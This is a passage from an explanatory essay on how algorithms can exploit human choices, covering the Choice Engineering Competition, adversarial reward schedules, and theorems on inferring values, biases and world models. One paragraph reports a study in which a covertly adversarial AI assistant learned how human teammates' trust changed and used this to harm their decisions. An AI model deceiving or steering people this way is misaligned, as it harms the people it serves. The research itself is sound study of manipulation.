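An exploiter that understood why people choose as they do might still do better. The Choice Engineering Competition used the same game, so it offers a rough test of this. Dan and Loewenstein announced it in 2019 to compare "choice engineers", who use quantitative models, with "choice architects", who use qualitative psychological principles. Research teams submitted designs for placing the rewards. Static designs fixed every reward in advance, with about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements, while dynamic designs could respond to the player's choices. The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and each played against one design.

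Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, report that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule came from the CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) model and clearly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. Roughly, CATIE assumes that people consider what an option paid in similar situations before, follow trends, repeat their last choice and sometimes explore. Q-learning assumes only that people track average rewards, which misses part of their behaviour. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* reports that a good outcome makes people more likely to choose an option in the long run but can make them less likely to choose the best one in the short run.

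*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a very different design. Its algorithm, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), is based on three assumptions about people: they enjoy discovering and keeping up a pattern, they dislike it when the pattern breaks, and they test their guesses by looking for confirmation. The algorithm first rewarded every second choice of the target option, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that the player always had a slightly new pattern to work out. If she tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she had committed to the target again. The algorithm placed most of the other option's rewards on turns when a committed player would expect the target to be rewarded, and left any remaining ones until the end.

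Two versions of RaCaS scored 70.4% and 69.2%, more than any other entry. RaCaS does not use a quantitative model, but its scores are compatible with the verdict in favour of such models if that verdict is about static schedules, where CATIE won. The best static schedule scored about 65%, judging by the differences that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report between it and RaCaS. The RaCaS team had also entered static schedules. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its members, describes how the team put the target's rewards early, to make a good first impression, and hid the other option's rewards on turns just after a success, when people rarely switch.

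| Design | What it assumes about people | Adapts to the player | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on a network (2020 experiment) | Only what the network learned from earlier choices | Yes | 70% |
| RaCaS | Patterns attract them and broken patterns put them off | Yes | 69.8% |
| CATIE schedule | They mix averaging, trends, inertia and exploration | No | About 65% |
| RaCaS team's best static schedule | First impressions last, and people stay after a success | No | About 64% |

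*Behind RaCaS* notes that the difference between the team's best static schedule and the winning schedule was not statistically significant. Adapting to the player seems to have mattered more than the kind of theory behind the design. The adversary, which was built only from recorded choices, did as well as RaCaS, which was built from ideas about what people enjoy. This comparison is loose because the results come from separate experiments.

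Understanding people may have reduced the amount of data needed. The adversary needed the records of 484 players, whereas the idea for RaCaS came from colleagues who tried the team's static schedules and kept saying they thought they had figured out the logic. A behavioural model fitted to choices alone could not have used those remarks. The designers of RaCaS needed the psychology, but the finished algorithm just counts choices and turns and follows rules, without attributing enjoyment or hypotheses to anyone.

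The designers' own explanation may also be wrong. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they cannot tell whether players liked the predictability, liked the sense of control, or wanted to avoid risk. RaCaS works whichever explanation is correct, as the shop owner's prices do.

*Learning to Lie* found a similarly small gap between a model learned from data and one based on cognitive psychology, in a group task. An AI assistant, which the human team members did not know was adversarial, learned a model of how their trust changed and used it to harm the team's decisions. The model learned from data predicted people's judgements of their teammates better, but the psychological model was nearly as accurate, and the assistant harmed the team effectively with either.

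Players who faced RaCaS were trying to earn as much as they could, but they collected about 25 rewards on average, as many as they would have found by choosing at random. Players who faced the other designs collected three to five more. Within the RaCaS group, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents and the rest earned 24.6. Part of that gap could reflect differences between the players themselves, since nobody assigned them to choose evenly.

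### Looking inside the predictor

The network in the 2020 experiments was hard to interpret, so George, Iyer and colleagues reanalysed the bandit and go/no-go tasks in *Attractor Inversion* (2026) using networks with only four internal units. They looked for fixed points, the levels of preference at which a network would settle if the same event kept recurring. For the event "chose this option and got nothing", the fixed point rose from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under the adversary. Read as log-odds, these values mean that the probability of choosing that option rose from about 44% to about 75%. Under the adversary, players came to stay with an option even when it repeatedly gave no reward.

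The fixed points for rewarded choices did not change significantly. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary targets specific components of human decision-making and leaves others intact. They also note that the original, opaque network supported the same manipulation without revealing which components were involved. An exploiter can therefore use a component that no one, including the exploiter, can identify. But the behavioural data do contain a pattern that corresponds closely to persistence after failure, and a four-unit network is enough to reveal it.

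George and colleagues also report that players with lower fixed points before the manipulation tended to be more susceptible to it, with a correlation of −0.60, and that 36% of players resisted. They propose monitoring fixed points to detect manipulation. But the correlation could partly reflect how susceptibility is defined. If it means the change from a player's starting point, players who start lower have further to rise, and the correlation would be negative even if everyone ended up in the same place.

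### How far the results carry

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Players in the bandit task could earn at most 50 cents on top of a fixed payment of 40 cents. In the trust game, someone who never invested would have kept two dollars. Errors in the go/no-go task cost no money, so that result shows that the adversary could influence people but is weak evidence that it exploited them. People might choose more carefully, or become suspicious sooner, if they had more to lose.

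All the participants were online workers, and for the go/no-go task Dezfouli and colleagues analysed only those who made fewer than 32 errors. The games lasted only a hundred choices, so players had little time to notice a pattern in where the rewards appeared, and they had not been warned to look for one.

The designers controlled every reward that a player saw, which few exploiters outside a laboratory can do. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. After correction for publication bias, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The two figures come from very different settings, but the difference is a reason not to expect a 70% success rate from someone who can change only the wording of a form.

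The network learns from ordinary games, but an adversary that pushes players as far as it can will tend to create games unlike any in the records, and the network's predictions for those games are likely to be poor. Larger samples would not necessarily remove this weakness in the method. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks to limit the problem. They also suggest testing the adversary on people, adding the new games to the data, retraining and repeating.

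Predicting people's ordinary choices accurately is not enough to steer them either. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), an evaluation of Centaur, a large model of human behaviour, illustrates this with a deliberately simple model that assumes people repeat their last choice. In a task where the better of two options changes partway through, this model predicts each next choice reasonably well, because people mostly repeat themselves. But when it plays the task on its own, it does not behave like people, because rewards have no influence on it. An adversary that practised on such a model by varying the rewards would therefore learn nothing about how to steer a person.

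## Why behaviour does not show which part is value and which is bias

The network that learned to predict players' choices did not separate what the players wanted from the mistakes they made. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that nobody could do so using only the choices, however many they had.

### A planner and a reward function

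Their model of a person has two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she values it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains both her skill at getting what she values and all her biases. A decomposition of her policy π is any pair that produces it:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who knows π completely, and so can predict everything she will do, could work out R.

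Behaviour cannot show which part is value and which is bias, because every reward function fits every policy under some planner. For any reward function R and any policy π, there is a planner p that ignores its input and always returns π, so p(R) = π. For example, if a woman walks to her office every morning, her behaviour is consistent with valuing only being at sea and having a planner that sends her to the office whatever she values.

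No observation can rule out such a planner, however absurd it seems, because a planner specifies what she would do under every possible reward function and she only ever acts on the one she has. Assuming that her planner is perfectly rational would exclude many reward functions, but her behaviour cannot confirm that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

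### The cake buyer

Suppose a woman buys one item from a travelling seller whenever he visits. On the 40% of evenings when she has worked late, she is tired and buys cake. On the other evenings she buys fruit. The seller earns 2 on cake and 1 on fruit, so a visit on a random evening earns him 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 on average. If he knows which days she works late, he can visit then and earn 2.

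Her purchases fit at least three accounts. She may value her health and want fruit every evening, but choose badly when she is tired. She may value cake when tired and fruit when rested, and get what she wants. Or she may value fruit when tired and cake when rested, and always choose the option she values less. In the table, the item she values more is worth 1 and the other 0, and her loss is 1 minus the value of the item she chose.

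| Account of her | Values when tired | Values when rested | Planner | Seller earns, tired / random evening | Her loss, tired / rested evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, with a fatigue bias | Fruit | Fruit | Picks the better item only when rested | 2 / 1.4 | 1 / 0 |
| Cake when tired | Cake | Fruit | Always picks the better item | 2 / 1.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Reversed values and planner | Fruit | Cake | Always picks the worse item | 2 / 1.4 | 1 / 1 |

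The accounts agree on everything the seller can observe or earn. They disagree only on whether she is worse off for what she buys.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Many theories fit any body of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The reversed account looks needlessly complicated, so one might expect the same preference to exclude it here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question (its Kolmogorov complexity). By that measure, three useless decompositions are among the simplest:

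- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** She values nothing, and her planner returns π whatever she values.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for doing what π does.** Each action that π prescribes has a reward of 1 and every other action 0. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She is then perfectly rational and values exactly what she does.
- **The double negative of that pair.** Each action that π prescribes has a reward of −1, and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward. She is then perfectly irrational and always does what she likes least.

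The last two are the "cake when tired" and the reversed accounts of the cake buyer.

These three pairs are simple because each needs only the shortest program for π and a few more instructions. Any program for a decomposition can be turned into a program for π by adding a few instructions to run the planner on the reward function, so no decomposition can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. If that program takes a million bits and the extra instructions take at most a hundred in each case, every decomposition takes at least 999,900 bits, and each of these three takes at most 1,000,100.

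A decomposition of behaviour into values and biases that people would find reasonable is probably longer, since it has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The decomposition would also have to define what counts as a mistake, even where people disagree. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people give different answers about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a problem about gambles.

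Even if a reasonable decomposition of behaviour into a planner and a reward function were short, simplicity would not distinguish it from its negative. The negative reverses the sign of both, which leaves the policy unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true decomposition is written "0", and choosing the shortest program would then give the right answer. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign take only short programs. For such languages they prove that the three useless pairs are close to the shortest possible and that a pair and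 its negative have similar lengths. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and they call their general statements of these results "semi-formal". They only conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the reasonable decomposition is longer.

Hypotheses of "close" or "similar" complexity can still differ greatly in probability. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. But a difference that small is a poor reason to believe that someone likes what she does, because it can depend on accidents of the language, such as whether its command for finding the largest number in a list is shorter than its command for finding the smallest.

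Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the problem remains if the measure counts running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three useless pairs, but it would still allow a planner that combines two of them, using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

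### What the seller needs and what a helper needs

The seller needs to know only the part of π that concerns cake, fruit and tiredness. This supports the claim that an agent can know enough to exploit someone without labelling anything as a value or a bias. He could even believe a false theory of her, such as the reversed account, and still call on the right evenings.

Someone who wanted to help her would need to separate her values from her biases. Suppose an assistant chooses for her on tired evenings. The right choice is fruit if she values health and cake if she values cake when tired. A wrong choice gives her a loss of 1. Tossing a coin limits her expected loss to one half whichever she values, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general theorem by Tom Everitt and others. For any policy an agent follows, there is some reward function under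 which the policy falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the greatest possible shortfall.

Calling the sale manipulative also requires a decomposition, at least on the definition that Armstrong and Mindermann propose. They say that an agent overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her policy leads to high regret, meaning that she gets much less value by that reward function than she could have obtained. They count everything from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery as overriding. The seller does the same thing for the same money whichever account of the cake buyer is right. By choosing a tired evening, he overrides her reward function if she values health, but not if she values cake when tired. On the reversed account, she chooses badly every evening, so the timing of his call makes no difference to her.

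The definition has problems, some of which are acknowledged in the paper that proposes it. It has no natural baseline, so an agent that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding her reward function. It also doesn't capture self-determination. An agent that cared only about R would have a reason to take decisions away from an irrational person, for instance by locking up the cake, and a lie that led her to the best option would not count as an override. The definition therefore measures harm better than it captures what people usually mean by manipulation. One could instead define manipulation by its methods. A definition based on lying might not need R, but one based on bypassing someone's reasoning would still require a way to tell which of her responses are reasoning.

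Exploitation, in the sense of gaining at someone's expense, likewise depends on which part of that person's behaviour is value and which is bias. An observer who knew every choice the woman would ever make and every cent the seller earned could not tell from this alone whether he exploits her.

### When the exploiter knows only part of the policy

Nobody knows another person's whole policy. The seller has seen the woman on some evenings, and he may want to try something new, such as taking orders at noon for an evening when she expects to be tired. If fatigue distorts her choices, she will probably order fruit at noon, and he will earn 1. If she values cake when tired, she will probably order cake, and he will earn 2. He has no records of orders placed at noon. The three useless decompositions can't help him, because each is built from π and so makes no prediction where π is unknown. A guess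 about what she values and where her judgement fails at least gives him a prediction.

Economists infer preferences for a similar reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of car taxes in Denmark. The tax on new cars had long been very high and varied little, so past data could not show directly how people would respond to a large cut. Kenneth Gillingham and others used car owners' choices under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated their behaviour under different taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher petrol tax made most citizens better off, increased revenue and reduced emissions. By contrast, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that imitation learning, which copies behaviour without inferring preferences, works well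 when data are abundant and new situations resemble the old ones.

But a decomposition can fit every past choice and still predict new ones badly. Consider a student who takes a two-year course that leads to a good job. She may value the job. She may instead value enrolling, dislike dropping out just as strongly, and care nothing for the job. In both cases she enrols and finishes. If the job disappeared, she would stay away in the first case and enrol in the second. Rawat and Rust give the general form of this ambiguity. If r is a reward function that explains someone's behaviour, so is

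r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) P(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, P the probability of reaching it, and β the weight of the next period relative to the present one. The function h can assign any number to each situation. In effect, the new reward function adds a bonus when the person enters a situation and subtracts it when she leaves. This changes none of her choices as long as actions keep their usual consequences, but r and r′ can predict different behaviour when those consequences change.

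This ambiguity exists even if her planner is known and has no systematic bias. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that no amount of data from one environment can remove it. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. That remedy requires knowing how she plans, so it doesn't solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise, where the planner is also unknown. In their problem, a planner-reward pair and its negative predict the same behaviour in every environment.

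Uncertainty about a person's beliefs also limits prediction. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an artificial agent that chooses between two treatments and correctly understands their effects on its usual patients. An observer knows the agent's goal and has seen all the results. The agent must then treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Its past behaviour fits two models of the disease, one favouring the first treatment for these patients and the other favouring the second. The observer can infer only that the agent puts the second treatment's advantage between −0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. This range rules out some beliefs but includes both negative and positive values, so the observer cannot predict the choice.

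Partial knowledge therefore weakens the claim that an exploiter needs no notion of values and biases. It may do better with one, and attributing desires may also be a more compact way to store predictions than a long table of choices. But the exploiter only needs a decomposition that predicts well, which may not be the true one. If the health account predicts that the woman will order fruit at noon, the seller could equally use its exact negative, which makes the same prediction by assuming that she values whatever is bad for her and usually picks what she values less.

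Suppose he tries it and she does order fruit. Her noon order is now part of the known policy, but it does not settle what she values. Perhaps her judgement is clear at noon and fatigue distorts it later. Or perhaps at noon she underestimates how much she will enjoy cake in the evening, in which case ordering fruit is the mistake.

### Assumptions that could settle the split

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, hardly anyone would seriously consider that the cake buyer hates everything she buys. Agreement makes the assumptions convenient but doesn't prove them, and disagreements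 between and within cultures suggest that people share only some of them.

Information about how someone reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect her cards to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning would differ, because she relies on the cards in the first case and on Bob's behaviour in the second. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell what she wants, but would first have to know what the variables in it represent.

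Other researchers have tried to model human error directly. A common starting point is noisy rationality, the assumption that people usually choose better options but sometimes make random errors, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. Tan, Carroll and colleagues object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that many human errors are systematic. Adding known biases to the model would still leave out any that psychologists have not yet discovered.

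Rohin Shah and others proposed learning people's biases from data together with their preferences. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, this method assumes that the real planner is not too far from a noisily rational one, and that the learner can study some cases in which it already knows what the person values. If someone told the learner that the cake buyer values her health, it could measure how fatigue affects her choices and look for the same effect in her other decisions. But whoever supplies that information still has to separate her values from her biases. Tan and colleagues add that without some limit on the kinds of error people make, the learner is not guaranteed to find the real ones.

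The suggested limit is resource rationality, the view that many apparent biases are good uses of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, people act out of habit, for example, because planning is hard when time is short. They overestimate the chance of extreme events because someone who can consider only a few possibilities does well to include the most important ones. The cake buyer might find it harder to think about next month's health when she is tired, and so decide by taste. If so, we would expect her to buy fruit more often when something makes the comparison easier.

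Tan and colleagues use limits on computation to decide which planners are likely, and say only that this approach "may avoid" the problem of the useless decompositions. It does count against the reversed account, because a planner wastes computation if it works out the best option in order to avoid it. It counts less clearly against the "cake when tired" account, in which the person has hardly anything to work out. Rejecting that account would require a further assumption about values, such as that they do not change with tiredness. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt theories that count biases as optimal for the environment in which humans evolved, because they think it is certainly false that human goals are roughly those of evolution, as such theories assume. This objection has less force against Tan and colleagues, who do not take people's goals from evolution.

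Several recent studies include such limits in their models and estimate them from behaviour. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose limited memory gives them false beliefs, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* infers biases of attention. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for tasks that reveal the limits on a person's planning, because inferring rewards alone generally can't recover those limits. All three studies gain precision by assuming most of the planner's structure in advance.

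Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied how much knowing a person's bias exactly would help in inferring their values from behaviour. They considered people who discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value. In their example, k is 1, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16, and the benefits 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naïve planner, who does not foresee this change, buys the membership and never uses it.

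Another naïve customer with the same discounting might like owning a membership and hate exercise. If buying is worth 1 to him and exercising −40, he also buys and stays away. Without discounting, the first customer would exercise, because −1 − 16 + 30 is positive, but the second would not. Skalse and Abate prove that, even with unlimited data and a fully known planner, behaviour usually leaves open what a person would do if he discounted the future consistently. The gym can take both men's money without telling them apart, but a friend would need to know which is which to give them good advice.

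Experiments may reveal more than observation alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) analyses a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail. The observer sees her choices but not the results. Suppose two options succeed 50% and 80% of the time, but the user notices only 60% of the successes. To her, they seem to succeed 30% and 48% of the time. She will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the options had those lower rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that, in this case, no analysis of her choices can determine whether she is biased more reliably than guessing.

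Confirmation bias is easier to detect if the observer can interfere. In the model, a user with this bias tends to perceive a failure as a success when she already expects the option to succeed. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two kinds of user were 90% distinguishable after 16 rounds if the observer could also force them to keep choosing the option, and after 27 if it could not. The test cannot detect the user who merely overlooks some successes, because she perceives failures just as an unbiased user does. It remains an open question whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias.

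Biechy and colleagues did not test people, and they consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use. Their method works only because they assume the user wants successes and has one of two known planners. Outside the model, someone who keeps returning to a restaurant after bad meals may be ignoring the evidence, or she may like the owner. Deliberately serving her more bad meals would show how long she keeps returning, and the restaurant needs to know only that to profit from her.

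## When competence requires a world model, and of what

The restaurant owner and the shop owner have narrow tasks, but an agent with many different goals may have to know more. Several mathematical results show what an agent must have learned about its environment, which may include people, given how well it performs.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If the title were true in a strong sense, anything that reliably steered people would have to model them.

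The theorem in the paper is weaker. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as it becomes less predictable. In a room with two identical heaters, a thermostat that picks a heater at random each time keeps the temperature as steady as one that always uses the left heater, but the random choice adds needless complexity. Conant and Ashby proved that the best regulators without such needless complexity respond to each state of the system with one fixed action. They called these regulators models because their behaviour follows the system's like a simplified copy.

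Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the proof therefore covers only some good regulators. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that its definition of a model is also too broad. A heater that follows a fixed rule of staying on all year would count as a model if this happened to keep the room at a steady temperature.

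*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) contrasts the theorem with the internal model principle, a more precise result from control engineering. According to this principle, a controller that must completely cancel some class of disturbances in a linear system has to contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a device that cancels a steady hum must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency. Engineers have no equally general result for nonlinear systems, which surely include people.

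Ruffini's own version uses program length, as Armstrong and Mindermann did. He compares the shortest program that reproduces a record of the outcome when the regulator is on with the shortest one when it is off. Let Δ be the number of bits the regulator saves, and M the number of bits that the programs for the regulator and its world share. If shorter programs are more likely a priori, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the record, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). If the regulator saves 20 bits but shares only 10 with its world, the factor 2^(M − Δ) is about one thousandth. A regulator that saves many bits therefore probably shares a lot of information with its world, but that information need not form a separate part that simulates anything.

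### Models that an observer ascribes

Virgo and colleagues keep the slogan but redefine what it means to have a model. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the two never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that accompany x in this set. They prove that these attributed beliefs change after each action and observation as a consistent reasoner's would, apart from some forgetting, so every good regulator has a model in this sense.

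Suppose a subscriber is content one month and restless the next. If she gets a discount in a restless month, she becomes content again; otherwise she cancels. One company's program alternates between full price and a discount, and by chance its discounts fall in her restless months. An observer can say that the program believes she is content in the full-price months and restless in the others. A rival company's program sends a discount every month. It also keeps her, at greater cost, but an observer can ascribe only one unchanging belief to it, that she is either content or restless.

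Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which does its job just by existing, yet their theorem allows an observer to interpret it as having a model. A detective, whose ascribed beliefs narrow as clues come in, is at the other extreme. They stress that the observer decides what counts as the agent, its goal and the set of states to consider, so two observers can ascribe different beliefs to the same system.

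This is the weak sense of "represent". The alternating program is just a switch that flips each month, and it would flip the same way for a subscriber who was never restless. Because the theorem applies to every exploiter that reliably keeps its victim where it wants her, it cannot show that any of them needs a model in a stronger sense.

### What competence at many goals reveals

Richens and colleagues require more of the agent, so they can conclude more about it. Their environment has a finite number of states, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities do not change over time. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

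The simplest goal is to reach a certain state now, in the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

An agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, a competent agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

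The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices between alternatives. Suppose a seller can offer cake at a door, and each offer leads to a sale with probability P. His goal is either to turn left first and then sell at most k cakes in 50 offers, or to turn right first and then sell more than k in 50 offers. He cannot change how many people buy, so he does best to choose the more likely alternative. He turns right when k is small and switches to left as k grows. The switch happens at about the median number of sales, so dividing that value of k by 50 gives an estimate of P. An observer who knows which way he turns for every k can make this estimate without seeing any sales.

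If P is 0.5, the probability of at most 24 sales in 50 offers is 0.444, and the probability of more than 24 is 0.556. With a failure rate of 0.1, the seller must pick an alternative with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.556, or 0.50, so he has to turn right when k = 24. When k = 25, the two probabilities are swapped and he has to turn left. He switches at 25, which gives an estimate of exactly 0.5.

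The switch does not always fall so neatly. In general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Fifty offers make a goal of depth 101, with one sub-goal for the opening turn and two for each offer, because the seller must return to the door and then obtain the required result. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075. The table shows how the bound changes.

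| P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error | Error relative to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 401 | 0.037 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.224 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.032 | 65% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 | 148% |

Deeper goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 901 still gives an error of at most 0.075. Rare events are harder to detect. If one offer in a hundred leads to a sale, the most likely result of 50 offers is no sale, with a probability of 0.605. Even a perfect seller would then turn left for every k, just as he would if nobody ever bought cake. These goals cannot distinguish any probability below about 1.4% from zero.

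This procedure infers the environment from an agent's behaviour and a known goal, unlike attempts to infer what people want from their behaviour. It shows that the information is in the agent's policy, but Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent plans with it or "knows" these probabilities in any deeper sense.

They also tried a simplified procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank at the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result may therefore apply to less reliable agents than the proof requires, though the environment tested was very small.

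### Why one-step goals require so little

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent whose goals end with the next step can have a policy that implies no limit on any transition probability. For example, to make the best offer tonight, a seller only has to know that cake is more likely to sell than fruit. The chances of a sale could be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%.

The shop owner and the swindler are in this position. Each sale or reply is a separate goal, so repeating their choices thousands of times does not add depth. Both can do well with a ranking of prices or messages.

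The adversary in the trust game had to look ahead, but it had a single goal. The first theorem doesn't cover it either, because the proof compares an agent's answers to many goals. So neither theorem covers an exploiter with one long-term goal, and what such an exploiter needs to know depends on that goal.

### Chance, hidden states and memory

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state of its environment. Neither assumption suits an agent that deals with people, whose thoughts are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

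If an agent can choose at random, an observer can be sure of learning the probabilities from its choices only if its failure rate is below one half. At one half or above, the agent could toss a coin whenever a goal offered two alternatives. It would pick the better one half the time, and so succeed at least half as often as the best agent, while its choices revealed nothing. Below one half, it must choose the more likely alternative more often whenever the difference is large, so an observer can again estimate the probabilities, though less precisely.

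Cifuentes also found simpler goals that reveal the same information. For example, a perfect agent might choose between trying to make a sale on its next offer and trying to make no sale on its next three offers. If it prefers the second, the chance of a sale must be below about 0.32, and similar comparisons narrow it down further.

In the result for hidden states, even an agent that can see nothing can complete the required number of trials by wandering at random, because it has unlimited time. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, which is between the alternatives. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay were penalized. The result also depends on the goals being about the real state of the environment. If they concern only what the agent observes, a perfect agent need not know the underlying world.

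The type of goal therefore matters for an exploiter. A seller who wants purchases has a goal about what he observes. Someone who wants a voter to sincerely trust a candidate, whatever she says in public, has a goal about a hidden state. He can succeed by luck, but to choose reliably between two such goals, he would need to know how his actions affect her trust.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with good performance on average. The agent makes bets, such as whether a customer will buy if the agent offers her a warranty. Suppose she buys with probability p, let m be the distance between p and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent bets the wrong way. Its shortfall, as a share of the best possible success rate, is

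w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If she buys 80% of the time, m is 0.3 and the shortfall is 0.75w. An agent with a shortfall of 3% on such customers can bet wrongly only 4% of the time. If she buys 52% of the time, it can bet wrongly 39% of the time with the same shortfall. Good average performance thus requires an agent to predict people well mainly where wrong predictions would greatly reduce its performance.

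Such bets do not fully reveal p. An agent that always bets correctly might be unable to tell a 60% chance from a 90% one, since the right bet is the same for both. Nayebi shows that p can be recovered if the agent must also choose between betting on the customer and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning.

An agent that cannot see everything also needs a memory. Two customers may look identical at the till even though earlier conversations show that one has an 80% chance of buying the warranty and the other a 20% chance. A policy that stores both conversations in the same way has to treat both customers alike, and its average shortfall is at least 37.5%. To achieve low regret, the agent must therefore store the conversations differently. Nayebi adds that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If two agents succeed at the same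 tests and store nothing superfluous, their memories divide the possible histories in the same way, but the theorems don't determine what names or codes the agents use for those distinctions.

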